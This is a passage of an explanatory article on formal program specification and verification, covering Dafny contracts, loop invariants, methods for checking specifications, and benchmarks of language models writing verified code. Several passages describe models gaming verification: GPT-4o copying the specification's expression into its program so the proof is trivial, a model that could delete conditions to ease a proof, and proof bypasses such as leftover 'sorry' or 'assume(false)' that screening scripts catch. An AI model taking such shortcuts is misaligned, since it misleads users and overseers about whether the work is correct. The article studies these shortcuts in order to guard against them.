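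The only remaining value is x = −2^31, or −2,147,483,648. Its negation is 2,147,483,648, one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer. On most machines the result wraps around to −2,147,483,648, so the "absolute value" is negative. A verifier would find this input by using its solver to search for an x for which x < 0 and neg(x) < 0.

A tester who draws inputs uniformly at random has a one in 2^32 chance of choosing this number on each test. A million tests have about a 0.023% chance of finding it (1,000,000 / 4,294,967,296), and a 50% chance takes about three billion tests. A tester who tries the smallest and largest permitted values, as good testers do, finds it immediately. Testing every input is also feasible for this program, but not for programs with much larger inputs. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod put the number of possible inputs to a program that reads one megabyte at around 10^1,000,000,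 compared with 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Their figure is too low, if anything, because a million bytes can take about 10^2,400,000 values.

Adding the precondition x > −2^31 rules out the counterexample and lets the proof succeed, but callers must then guarantee that condition. Storing the result in 64 bits works for every x and needs no precondition.

The official Dafny tutorial contains the same absolute-value program, and Dafny proves it correct with no precondition. The proof holds because integers in Dafny have no limit unless the programmer declares a type that has one. The tutorial's program for searching a sorted array relies on the same fact. It finds the middle of a range by computing (low + high) / 2, which is correct for unlimited integers. Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, warn that the sum can overflow on a real machine and recommend low + (high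 − low) / 2 instead. Copying the proved Dafny version into a language with 32-bit integers would introduce this bug.

The postcondition y ≥ 0 is also too weak, because the program y := 0 satisfies it. This affects code that calls Abs, since Dafny checks each method separately and relies only on the contracts of the methods it calls. In the tutorial's example, a programmer writes v := Abs(3) and then claims that v is 3. Dafny reports that it can't prove the claim, even though the code of Abs is right, because y ≥ 0 would also allow v to be 0 or 500. The tutorial therefore adds that y equals x when x is not negative and −x when it is. It also gives a shorter version, which requires that y ≥ 0 and that y is either x or −x.

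### A loop that runs any number of times

The absolute-value program has only two paths, so we can prove each one separately. We can't do this for a loop that may run three times or three million, so we need a loop invariant.

Furia and colleagues use the largest number in an array as an example. With an array a that has n numbers at positions 0 to n − 1, the program is:

```
i := 0;  m := a[0]
while i < n − 1 do
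    i := i + 1
    if a[i] > m then m := a[i]
```

A program that returns the largest number m in an array of length n has the precondition n ≥ 1, since an empty array has no largest number. The postcondition is that no number in the array is larger than m and that m is in the array. Both parts are necessary. For the array [3,7,5], the result 1,000 satisfies only the first part and the result 3 satisfies only the second.

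The invariant is that i is a valid position, so 0 ≤ i ≤ n − 1, and m is the largest number in positions 0 through i. For [3,7,5], m is 3 before the first pass and 7 after both the first and second passes. A proof that the program is correct must establish three things.

1. *The invariant is true at the start.* When i is 0, the only number from position 0 to position i is a[0], and m equals it. The precondition guarantees that a[0] exists.
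2. *Each pass preserves it.* Suppose m is the largest number up to position i, and i < n − 1. The pass moves i forward by one and keeps the larger of m and the new number. The largest of a group of numbers together with one more is either the old largest or the newcomer, so m is still the largest up to the new i. Since i was below n − 1, it is now at most n − 1.
3. *It is enough at the end.* The loop stops when i < n − 1 is false. The invariant limits i to at most n − 1, so i must equal n − 1. Then m is the largest number from position 0 to position n − 1, which is the whole array.

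The loop also finishes, because n − 1 − i falls by one on each pass and can't go below zero. The argument doesn't depend on the value of n, so it holds for an array of any length.

Choosing the invariant is the hard part, because a condition can be too strong to hold at the start or too weak to prove the result. "m is the largest number in the whole array" would be enough at the end, but it is usually false at the start. "i is between 0 and n − 1" is true at the start and every pass preserves it, but it doesn't mention m. Furia and colleagues describe an invariant as a more general form of the postcondition. Here they replace the fixed end of the array with the moving position i, so that "largest in the array" becomes "largest so far". Across 21 algorithms, they found that a small number of such changes produced the invariants.

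The doorman's program can use the same change. It goes through the list from left to right and appends to r each number that occurs once in the whole list. The invariant is that r contains exactly those numbers from the part of the list the program has already covered, once each and in order. When that part is the whole list, the invariant becomes the postcondition.

### Why the author has to help

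Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no tool can take any program and any specification and always answer correctly whether they match. Rice's theorem covers properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

A tool that could always decide whether a program returns the largest number in its array could also decide whether any program A finishes. It would only need to check a combined program that runs A, ignores its result, and then finds the largest number correctly. The combined program meets the specification exactly when A finishes. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so no such tool can exist.

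This difficulty can arise even in a simple-looking exercise. In *CLEVER*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote formal specifications in Lean for 161 of the 164 HumanEval problems. One problem involves finding prime numbers in the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. A program can search through the sequence for the next prime, but mathematicians don't know whether there are infinitely many such primes, so nobody can currently prove that the search always ends. Thakur and colleagues suggest that one way to handle such problems is to limit the program to a fixed number of steps.

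A tool can still prove many particular programs correct despite Rice's theorem, and the theorem doesn't make a finished proof hard to check. The author supplies what the tool can't find, such as a loop invariant, a mid-program assertion that breaks a long argument into shorter ones, or the entire proof.

It also makes a failed proof ambiguous. According to the Dafny tutorial, either the program and specification disagree or the tool could not prove something true, and it can be hard to tell which. The author can investigate by adding assertions and seeing which ones Dafny can prove. The failed claim about Abs(3) is a mild example, since the code was right and the proof failed only because the contract lacked the necessary information.

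### A relation or a reference program

The conditions for the doorman's list describe how the output relates to the input, but not how to compute it. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) likewise requires a specification to be a logical statement about only the input and output, independent of any particular program. One of its examples is a program that sorts the numbers at every third position in a list and leaves the others where they are. The specification has three conditions: the output is a rearrangement of the input, the numbers at every third position are in order, and the other numbers have not moved.

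A writer can instead supply a simple reference program and require the real program to give the same results. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod include reference programs among the forms that a checkable specification can take, and they note that people can write one in an ordinary programming language. In Python, a reference for the doorman's list takes one line:

```
[x for x in s if s.count(x) == 1]
```

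This keeps each x in s whose count is 1, in the original order. It is shorter than the four conditions and probably easier for most programmers to check. But it is slow because it rereads the whole list for each number, so a list of a million tickets requires a trillion comparisons. A faster program could count all the numbers in a single pass and then select the ones with a count of 1. With a proof that the two always give the same output, programmers could run the faster program and use the shorter one as its specification.

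The Dafny tutorial does this for the Fibonacci sequence. Its reference function, fib, follows the mathematical definition and adds the results for n − 1 and n − 2. This repeats so much work that computing fib(50) takes about 41 billion calls. The real program computes the same number in 49 passes of a loop, keeping the latest two numbers and adding them on each pass. Its postcondition is b == fib(n), which Dafny can prove without running fib.

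A reference program can reject correct answers when an input has more than one. Suppose a program must find the position of 7 in the sorted list [3,7,7,9], counting from 0. A reference that searches from the left returns position 1, so it would reject a program that returns position 2. Binary search, the usual fast method, repeatedly halves the range and may land on either 7. The tutorial's postcondition requires only that the number at the returned position is the one the user asked for. It accepts both methods, so the programmer can switch between them without changing the specification.

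It can also be hard to tell how much a proof against a reference program establishes. Thakur and colleagues describe a program that decides whether a list reads the same in both directions and has a sum no greater than some limit. When the specification contained that test as a single expression, GPT-4o copied it into the program, and the proof was trivial. They therefore wrote their own specifications in a logical form that Lean can't run. *WybeCoder* (2026) calls this remedy incomplete, because a model can still recover the usual recursive program from their logical description of the Fibonacci sequence. *WybeCoder* permits reference functions but requires the program to use loops and mutable variables.

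Copying the reference program is a serious flaw in a test of a model's ability, but it may not bother a user if the reference is correct and fast enough. However, the proof then provides no independent check, since any mistake in the reference is copied into the program.

Sometimes a reference program is the only reasonable choice. MD5, for example, turns a file into a short code through a long series of fixed steps, and no description of the right answer is simpler than the steps themselves. Thakur and colleagues note that a specification for MD5 must describe the exact computation, and they left that problem out of their collection.

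Writers often combine the two forms. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) includes a program that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of zeros and ones with the least significant digit first. A helper function, str2int, converts such a list to an ordinary number. The precondition is that the lists contain only zeros and ones, and the postcondition is that the result does too and that str2int(result) = str2int(v1) + str2int(v2). The specification doesn't need to mention carrying digits, the part a programmer is most likely to get wrong.

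Writing a specification that covers every input takes time, even for a small program. Thakur and colleagues spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and another 15 reviewing it, and some took over an hour. An experienced programmer could write most of the programs in a few minutes.

### Leaving behaviour open on purpose

The binary addition example lets the programmer choose whether to include extra zeros at the large end of the list. These zeros don't change the number, so [0,0,1] and [0,0,1,0] both represent 4, and either is acceptable as the sum of 3 and 1. This is convenient for a programmer who wants all results to have the same length, but someone who later compares lists to test whether two sums are equal may be surprised that equal sums can have different lists.

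The tutorial's search program has a similar gap. If the number isn't in the array, the postcondition requires only that the result be negative. The tutorial's code returns −1, but −7 would also satisfy the contract. A programmer who has seen only the code might write another program that checks for −1, which would break if someone replaced the search with a version that returned a different negative number. A verifier that also checked the calling program would catch this mistake, because it would rely on the search's contract rather than its code.

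Whether to leave something open depends on who will rely on it. The doorman may want his list in the original order so that he can compare it with the sales record. If he only looks numbers up, the order condition is too strong, and dropping it lets the programmer return a sorted list, which is faster to search. The specification then still needs the ban on repeats, which the order condition had implied. A writer who leaves a choice open should probably say so in a comment, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether the omission was deliberate.

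### What a postcondition leaves out

A plain postcondition describes only a program's result, but people usually care about more than that. The slow Fibonacci function meets the contract b == fib(n) just as well as the fast loop does. A careless or dishonest author could write a program for the doorman that returns the right list, also sends it to a stranger, and still meets its postcondition.

**Running time and memory.** A proof that a program ends gives no useful limit on how long it takes. *Maestro* (2026), a system in which AI agents develop proofs together, therefore has a separate judge look for faults that a proof could miss, such as a program that gives the right answers but runs too slowly. An author can also put a limit in the specification by adding a counter that increases on every pass through a loop, with a postcondition such as steps ≤ 2 × |s|. In Dafny, the counter can be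 a "ghost" variable, which exists only for the proof and is removed from the finished program. A similar counter can track memory. These counters measure steps and units of storage, so a limit in seconds also requires a model of the processor. If the programmer forgets to count a command that uses a lot of time or memory, the proven limit is meaningless.

**Changes to other data.** The division contract in the first section allowed a program to overwrite its own input. Dafny prevents this for simple inputs by making them read-only. Arrays are different, since a program may need to change one in place, so a method must list what it may change:

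```
method Sort(a: array<int>)
  modifies a
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))
```

The word "old" refers to the value before the program ran, so the last line requires the same numbers as before, in any order. The "modifies" line lets Sort change a but no other existing array. If the calling program has another sorted array b, Dafny can prove that b is still sorted after the call. Without the "modifies" line, Dafny would reject any version of Sort that changed a.

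A specification can cover network messages by treating them as part of the program's output. It then describes a trace, a record of everything the program sent and received, and might require that the trace contain no outgoing messages. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod include programs that check such traces among their forms of specification. Some languages use types instead. In Haskell, a function's type normally shows whether the function can use files or the network.

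Preconditions and postconditions describe the start and end of a run, which is adequate if nothing else changes the data in between. But if two copies of a booking program run concurrently and check the same seat at the same moment, both can find it free and sell it, though each would have met its contract if it had run alone. The Dafny reference manual describes the language as sequential, meaning it runs one command at a time. Separation logic, an extension of Hoare's rules, lets an author state which part of memory each running program controls. Temporal logic adds terms such as "always" and "eventually", so a specification can require that every booking request eventually gets an answer. Lahiri counts concurrency among the open problems for writing specifications with AI, and asks what a postcondition would mean for code that responds to events as they arrive.

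Invariants still work for concurrent programs, but they must account for how far each program has run. Furia and colleagues quote a puzzle by Leslie Lamport, who developed this kind of invariant. In a version with two programs, all variables start at 0. Program A sets xA to 1 and then copies xB into yA, while program B sets xB to 1 and then copies xA into yB. Their commands may interleave in any order. No contract for A alone can guarantee that yA ends up as 1, because A might finish before B starts.

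Together, the two programs guarantee that at least one of yA and yB ends as 1. The invariant is that any program past its first command has set its x to 1, and that if both programs have finished, then yA or yB is 1. The program that finishes last copies its value after the other has finished, so that value must be 1.

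## Checking that the specification says what is wanted

A verifier can check a program against its specification, but no tool can check that the specification says what the user wants, because that exists only in the user's head. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is right. Still, a machine can find many crude mistakes with a little help, so it is sensible to run the quick checks before asking the user to review the specification.

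### Inputs that the precondition permits

The precondition is a good place to start, because a mistake there can make every later proof worthless. Suppose a programmer wants to require a non-empty list a, sorted from smallest to largest with no repeats, and writes:

```
requires |a| > 0
requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < |a| && 0 <= j < |a| ==> a[i] < a[j]
```

The programmer meant to require i < j but left it out. The condition therefore also applies when i and j are both 0, where it requires a[0] < a[0]. No non-empty list satisfies this, so the precondition permits no input. Since a contract covers only permitted inputs, the verifier will accept any program.

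To find such a mistake, the programmer can ask a solver for an input that satisfies the precondition, or try to prove something absurd from the precondition, such as 0 = 1. If that proof succeeds, the precondition contradicts itself. An impossible postcondition is less dangerous because it makes every proof fail, which somebody would soon investigate. The attempt to specify an average with 2 × r = a + b had this effect.

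A precondition can also permit some inputs while excluding others that users need. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* that excluding valid inputs makes a program artificially easy to verify. For example, a precondition that the list contains no repeated number would make the duplicates program trivial, since it could return every list unchanged. The programmer should therefore check that the precondition permits several ordinary inputs, as well as awkward ones such as the empty list.

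### Right answers and altered answers

The next check uses inputs whose correct outputs are known. If the specification rejects a correct output, it is too strong or its author misread the request. Because a computer can't always evaluate a condition with quantifiers, *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) keeps the contract but replaces the program's body with commands that fix one input and return its known output. Dafny then tries to prove the contract for that case.

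Lahiri tried this on a published collection of 153 Dafny specifications for short programming problems. His prototype could handle 64 of them. In three cases, a specification that reviewers had approved failed the check because the people who built the collection had miscopied the known answer, for instance by giving the cube of 5 as 25.

A specification that accepts every correct answer may still be useless, because the postcondition "true" accepts every answer, right or wrong. The specification's author therefore needs wrong answers to test it on, which a tool can make by altering correct ones. Lahiri's tool generated up to five altered outputs per test. It flipped true to false, added or subtracted a small number, changed or added a character in a string, and dropped or inserted an element in a list. The specification's score is the share of these altered outputs that it rejects.

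One of the specifications was for the elements that two lists share, the case in which an expert rating of "strong" turned out to be wrong. GPT-4 had written two conditions, equivalent to these:

```
ensures forall n :: n in r ==> n in a[..] && n in b[..]
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] != r[j]
```

Here r is the result, and a[..] and b[..] are the two lists. The conditions require that every number in the result occurs in both lists and that the result has no repeats. One test used the lists [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], which share the elements 4 and 5. The table shows whether several outputs meet GPT-4's conditions, and whether they meet them when "implies" (==>) in the first condition is replaced with "if and only if" (<==>).

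| Output | Right? | With ==> | With <==> |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4,5] | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| [6] | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| [4,5,5] | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| [4] | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| [ ] | No | Accepts | Rejects |

GPT-4's version scored 0.6. Its first condition restricts which numbers can be in the result but doesn't require any to be included. The reviewers probably read the line as "the result contains the shared elements", which it resembles.

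Lahiri found the same mistake in a "strong" specification for removing one list's elements from another. A third specification, for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that no difference exceed the result, so for [1,5] it would accept 1,000 as well as 4. Apart from such exceptions, the scores agreed with the reviewers' ratings, with the strong specifications scoring above 0.66 and the weak ones below.

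The score depends heavily on which alterations the tool makes. If the tool had only inserted numbers into [4,5] and never dropped any, GPT-4's specification would have had a perfect score, because every inserted number is either one that the lists don't share or a duplicate, and the specification rejects both. An altered output can also be correct. If the user doesn't care about order, [5,4] is as good as [4,5], but a specification that accepts it still loses points. The accepted outputs are therefore worth checking as well as the score.

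### Wrong programs

Random alterations may not resemble the mistakes that programmers and models make. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, instead used wrong programs written by GPT-3.5. For each HumanEval problem, they asked it for 200 ordinary solutions and another 200 with a deliberate error. From the programs that failed at least one test, they kept one for each distinct set of failed tests. This left a median of 55 wrong programs per problem. A postcondition's score was the share of these programs whose output it rejected on at least one test input.

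The accidental errors were generally harder to catch than the deliberate ones. Nearly half of the postconditions that the researchers examined by hand checked the type of the result, such as whether it was a whole number. These checks rejected 27% of all the wrong programs but only 14% of the accidentally wrong ones. Postconditions that required part of the result to equal some expression rejected 89% of all the wrong programs.

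An author can do this on a small scale without a model. For the doorman's list, useful wrong programs to try would be one that keeps a copy of each repeated number, one that returns the right numbers in the wrong order, and one that always returns the empty list. Endres and colleagues' own postcondition for the doorman's reading would accept the last of these, because it only restricts which numbers may be in the result. GPT-4's postcondition for the other reading is even weaker. It requires only that the input and the result have equally many distinct numbers, so it accepts [7,8,9,10] as the result for [1,2,3,2,4].

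### Consequences that a person can judge

All these checks rely on someone supplying the right answers. If the author misread the request, the answers may contain the same misreading, and only the user can discover it. Most users can't read Dafny, but the author can work out what the specification implies, have the verifier prove it, and show the user the result in plain words.

Suppose the author of a program for a mailing list has written the doorman's specification by mistake. It implies that an address that appears twice in the list gets no letter, and the owner of the list will object to that at once. Useful consequences are often about extreme cases ("if every ticket has been copied, nobody gets in") or changes to the input ("adding a second copy of a number removes it from the result"). A failed proof can also reveal a mistake. For the shared elements, the author would expect to prove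 that a number in both lists is in the result, but GPT-4's version doesn't imply it.

A quicker check is to ask a model to translate the whole specification back into prose. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) includes this step in a system for judging specifications. In one of its problems, a program must decide whether a visitor's route through a museum is valid, meaning that each room connects to the next and that the visitor passes certain checkpoints in order. Claude's specification required only that the program return one of four permitted answers. The model Grok 4 translated it as a policy of "unconditional approval" for every route, which makes the fault easy to see. Another model then compared this translation with the original request and gave the match a score of 0. But its explanation compared the museum with an unrelated problem about mountain heights, so the right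 score may have been luck.

A translation can also hide a fault in the specification. Zeng and colleagues present a much fuller specification of the museum problem as a strong one. For every pair of checkpoints, it requires that the visitor be in the earlier one at some point before being in the later one. Suppose the order is A, B, C and the visitor walks B, A, C, B. The specification accepts this route because A comes before the last B, A comes before C, and the first B comes before C. Yet the visitor never goes to A, then B, then C. Grok 4 translated a version of this specification with the same ordering rule. According to the translation, a valid route contains "the exact sequence of checkpoints", which is what the museum wants but not what the logic requires. A museum manager reading that sentence would have approved the specification, even though a verifier would have failed to prove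 the sentence.

### How well models write specifications

When GPT-4 wrote simpler postconditions for the HumanEval problems, more of them were correct, but they caught fewer wrong programs. When Endres and colleagues asked for a full description of the result, 63% of GPT-4's attempts accepted every right output, and these rejected 85% of the wrong programs on average. When they asked for a simple condition on one aspect of the result, 77% accepted every right output, but these rejected only 52% of the wrong programs.

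The researchers then used Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. They gave GPT-4 and a smaller model, StarChat, the comment documenting each faulty method, and in some runs the faulty code as well. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it failed a test on the faulty version and passed every test on the repaired one. The postconditions caught 64 of 525 bugs. One was in a method that breaks text into lines. The method's comment gave a maximum number of characters per line, but some lines came out longer. GPT-4 caught the bug with a one-line postcondition requiring that no line exceed the maximum.

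The one-in-eight figure pools 40 postconditions per method, from two models and two versions of the prompt. The best single set-up, GPT-4 given the faulty code, caught 47 bugs, or 9%. Only about 39% of its postconditions passed all the tests on the repaired code, and roughly another third compiled but rejected correct behaviour. A team looking for an unknown bug has no repaired version to compare with, so it would have to sort the real alarms from many false ones. It would also need a test that reaches the bug.

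These experiments used 2023 models and asked for the whole postcondition at once. In *Expecto*, Lee and Heo (2026) have a model write the specification in parts. The model first writes the top-level condition in logic and describes any helper conditions in prose. It then turns each helper into logic in the same way, and after every step a solver checks the unfinished specification against known answers.

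In one problem, a bomb clears the walls in its row and column of a grid, and the program must find a position where the bomb clears every wall. The known answer for a grid with a single cell is (1,1), so the problem counts positions from 1. If the model defines valid positions by counting from 0, the only valid position in that grid is (0,0). The solver can then show that the known answer will fail, however the model later defines "clears every wall", so the model can correct the mistake before writing definitions that depend on it.

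Lee and Heo compared Expecto with the two prompts from Endres and colleagues. For HumanEval+ and for APPS, a collection of harder contest problems, they counted a specification as good if it accepted all the right outputs and rejected more than half of the wrong ones. For Defects4J, it had to accept the passing tests and catch the bug.

| Collection | Expecto | Prompt for a full postcondition | Prompt for a simple postcondition |
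|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (164 problems) | 103 | 86 | 83 |
| APPS (127 problems) | 59 | 24 | 21 |
| Defects4J (501 methods) | 42 | 6 | 14 |

The requirement to reject half of the wrong outputs is lenient, and GPT-4's faulty specification for shared elements, with its score of 0.6, would have met a similar one. But Lee and Heo report that Expecto's totals stayed fairly stable when they required it to reject every wrong output. Most of the specifications that fell short were too weak: 42 on HumanEval+ and 51 on APPS accepted the right outputs along with too many wrong ones. (Readers of the papers should note that Lee and Heo call a specification "complete" if it accepts every right output, while Lahiri uses the word for one that rejects wrong outputs.)

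Their experiment also gives some idea of how much the checks help. With only syntax and type checks, Expecto produced 85 good specifications for HumanEval+ and 35 for APPS. Adding a solver check that the specification was neither contradictory nor trivially true raised these to 93 and 40. Adding three known answers per problem, which takes a user only a few minutes, raised them to 103 and 59.

### When one model writes everything

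Suppose a user asks a model to remove duplicates, and the model writes the specification, the program, the proof and the tests. If it wrongly takes the request to mean "keep one copy", all four will follow that reading. The proof will succeed and the program will pass the tests. The specification will accept the tests' expected answers and reject altered ones, because the expected answers are based on the same misreading.

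GPT-4 made this mistake in the collection that Lahiri examined. The task was to remove every number that occurred more than once. GPT-4 wrote a specification that kept one copy of each repeated number, and Dafny verified GPT-4's program against that specification. Lahiri's check rejected the specification only because people had supplied the known answers.

Qian and colleagues measured how often a model's own specification falls short. They wrote 400 small problems, 100 each for C, Java, Rust and Python. For each problem, a model received a request in prose and the function's name, inputs and output type. It wrote a specification, then had to write a program that a verifier would accept as meeting it. The researchers did not let the model change the specification afterwards. Anyone who uses a model this way needs the same rule, because otherwise the model could make the proof easier by deleting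 a condition.

The researchers had separately listed the conditions that each specification should contain. A solver tested whether the model's postcondition implied each guarantee on the list. For preconditions, it tested whether the model's condition permitted every input that the researchers' condition did, so a model got no credit for excluding valid inputs.

Across four models, the verifier accepted 71% of the programs, but the specification also covered the whole list in only about 44% of the problems. Nearly four in ten of the accepted programs were therefore proved against an incomplete specification. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, getting about 60% of problems fully right. One of its failures was on a function that should return x if a flag is true and y otherwise. The specification covered only the true case, so a program that always returned x would have satisfied it.

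The verifier's verdict is a poor indicator of whether a specification is complete. On the Rust problems, Kimi K2.7 Code had 91 of 100 programs accepted, both with its own specifications and with the researchers'. Of the 91 accepted with its own specifications, only 57 had complete ones. Having the models list the requirements one by one before writing the specification raised average coverage from 72% to 78%, but the share of accepted programs fell from 71% to 66%, since fuller specifications tend to be harder to prove.

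The scoring behind the 44% figure may be a little too strict. When a short request left a detail open, the researchers used their own interpretation to decide what counted as complete. The scoring also seems to depend partly on wording. One Rust specification described a shortened list in a single equation and got credit for two of three requirements, while a version that described the length and the elements separately got full credit. The missing false case is still a real omission, and the verifier could not have detected it.

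### When program and specification determine each other

Zeng and colleagues propose a check for missing conditions that needs neither known answers nor a list of requirements. Dafny must prove that the program meets the specification and that the specification permits no result except the program's.

Their example is a correct program, Max, for the larger of two numbers, with the postcondition max >= a. A small method like theirs tests whether the postcondition is strong enough:

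```
method OnlyOneAnswer(a: int, b: int)
{
  var guess: int := *;
  assume guess >= a;
  var answer := Max(a, b);
  assert guess == answer;
}
```

The first command picks an arbitrary number, and the "assume" line keeps only numbers that satisfy the postcondition. The "assert" line requires any such number to equal the program's result. With a = 3 and b = 4, the number 10 satisfies the postcondition but Max returns 4, so the check fails. Dafny uses only the contract of a called method, so the check tests whether two results that satisfy the same contract must be equal.

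This check would catch the false case that Claude Sonnet 5 left out, but it would also reject some correct specifications. Even with "if and only if", the specification for shared elements permits both [4,5] and [5,4], so it fails the check, although the user may not care about the order. Any specification that deliberately allows more than one output will fail for the same reason.

Zeng and colleagues also ran the check on 50 specifications written by experts. An earlier review had found faults in 10% of them, and the check found problems in another nine. Some of these may be harmless. In their example, a Dafny method swaps the first and last elements of an array, and they fault its specification for not requiring the array's length to stay the same. Dafny arrays can't change length, so that condition would add nothing. Other faults in published collections are certainly real, as the shared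 elements show, and the vericoding benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues also contains faulty specifications.

A program can be equivalent to its specification and still not be what anyone wants. For example, if a program keeps the first copy of each number and its specification requires exactly that, the two are equivalent, but both are wrong for the doorman. The check only tests whether the program and specification agree, and a model that writes both can make the same mistake in both.

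In the experiment, models received newly written problems and had four attempts at each. GPT-5 had the highest rate of equivalent pairs, at 2.65%. Zeng and colleagues found that these pairs often solved a simpler problem than the one requested, so they follow the equivalence check with a translation back into prose. Newer models may well produce far more equivalent pairs, but those pairs could still solve the wrong problem.

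### Has the difficulty only moved?

Critics of formal verification argue that it just moves the difficulty from checking the program to checking the specification, which fewer people can read. The shared elements example supports their argument, because experts missed a one-symbol mistake in a two-line specification.

Defenders reply that people can review a specification properly because it is shorter than the program and describes the result without the method. A fast sorting program may run to hundreds of lines, and a team may rewrite it several times for speed, but nobody has to review the two conditions for sorting again. Lahiri similarly argues that in larger software, one well-chosen invariant for a data structure can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions.

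The defenders are right when it is easier to say what makes an answer right than to find one, as in sorting, searching and file compression. Decompressing a compressed file must give back the original, however complicated the compression method is.

Reading the specification instead of the program helps much less when the task is mostly a list of decisions. For the function that returns x or y depending on a flag, the specification needs one condition for each case, which makes it as long as the program. The fuller museum specification takes about 50 lines of Dafny, two of its conditions repeat what others imply, and it still gets the order of the checkpoints wrong. A Python program for the same task takes about ten lines, so a reviewer would do better to read the program. Models can also turn an easy specification into a copy of the code. Endres and colleagues noticed that when their prompt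 included a reference program, more of the postconditions reimplemented it.

Even a long specification can be useful if its writer didn't also write the program. Suppose the two writers each misread one requirement in ten, independently. They will both misread about one requirement in a hundred, and the mistake will go unnoticed only if they misread it in the same way. If their readings differ, the proof fails and somebody has to find out why. If one model writes both from a single reading, up to one requirement in ten can go wrong unnoticed. Two people reading the same vague request won't be fully independent, but they will probably let fewer mistakes through.

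An author whose specification has grown too long can also specify less. The line-length condition in the Java example leaves out almost everything about how to break up text, yet it caught a real bug and anyone can understand it. For the museum, the author might require only that each room on a valid route connects to the next. The proof then covers only those connections, and the author has to check the order of the checkpoints with tests or another method.

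Sometimes a different form of specification is enough. The order of the checkpoints is awkward to state with quantifiers, but a simple reference program can walk along the route and tick off the next checkpoint when the visitor reaches it. The route is valid if every checkpoint is ticked off by the end. On the route B, A, C, B, the program ticks off A and then B, but the route never returns to C, so the program correctly rejects it. The museum manager could check that rule without knowing formal logic.

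## Having a model write the program and its proof

Once people have settled on a specification, someone has to write a program and prove that it meets the specification. An untrusted author can do both, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 works, whether the answer came from a mathematician or a guess. A proof checker likewise applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof.

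George Necula built a system on this difference in the 1990s and called it proof-carrying code. A computer that accepts programs from strangers publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may access only certain parts of memory. The stranger sends a program with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. If someone alters the program in transit, the proof will usually no longer be valid for it, and the computer will reject it. If the proof is still valid, the altered program also obeys the policy.

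In vericoding, the language model is the untrusted source of the code, and the specification replaces the safety policy. The checker rejects a wrong program, whether the error comes from a misreading of the task or a shortcut, unless the specification or another part of the trusted base is faulty.

Researchers were generating programs from specifications long before language models existed. In deductive synthesis, which Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger developed from the 1970s, a theorem prover tries to prove that a suitable output exists for every permitted input, and a tool extracts a program from the proof. A later method searches for the program. A solver proposes a candidate that works on a few inputs, a checker looks for an input on which it fails, and the solver must find a new candidate that also handles that input. Armando Solar-Lezama's system Sketch used this method in the 2000s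 to fill gaps in programs. Both methods were limited to small programs. The theorem prover had to find the whole proof with little guidance about which steps would help, and the search had too many candidates. With 20 choices for each piece of a program, there are about ten trillion programs of ten pieces, and each extra piece multiplies that number by 20.

### The loop

Vericoding keeps the cycle of proposing and checking, but a language model makes the proposals. A task is a file with a fixed specification and gaps for the program and the proof. For the first two conditions of the doorman's list, a Lean file could look like this:

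```
def onlyOnce (s : List Int) : List Int :=
  sorry

theorem onlyOnce_correct (s : List Int) :
    ∀ x, x ∈ onlyOnce s ↔ s.count x = 1 := by
  sorry
```

The word "sorry" marks a gap. The theorem is that a number x is in the result exactly when x occurs once in s. The model might fill the first gap with a command that keeps each number whose count is 1. Most of the proof then follows from the definition, but the model also has to show that a number with a count of 1 is in s.

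Bursuc and colleagues used the following loop for their vericoding benchmark:

1. The model receives the file and returns text for each gap.
2. The loop inserts this text into its own copy of the file, so the model can't change the specification.
3. A screening script looks for constructs that would bypass the check, such as a leftover "sorry" or the command "assume(false)", from which anything follows.
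4. The verifier or proof assistant checks the file.
5. If the file passes both checks, the task is solved. Otherwise the model receives the error messages and its failed attempt, and tries again until it reaches a fixed limit.

Some newer screens also check that the theorem is unchanged and that its proof relies on no new axioms, as *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes.

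*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives an example of the loop working on the task of finding the largest number in an array. The model's first loop invariant included the claim that the largest number so far equals the first number in the array, which is false once the program reaches a larger one. Dafny rejected the first three attempts. The fourth required only that the chosen number be the largest so far, and Dafny accepted it.

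### The vericoding benchmark

The benchmark that Bursuc and colleagues published in September 2025 has 12,504 formal specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They took some from existing collections. They used language models to write others from programming problems and library documentation, or to translate specifications from one language to another. About half (6,174) were new.

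They tested nine models, giving each five attempts per task, or ten on a difficult set about arithmetic with very large numbers. The main results exclude 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications.

| Language | Tasks | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,161 | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 2,166 | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 2,361 | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

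People usually quote the figures for "at least one model", but these pool up to 45 attempts at each task, or up to 90 in the difficult set. The best model alone solved about two thirds of the Dafny tasks and fewer than a fifth of the Lean ones.

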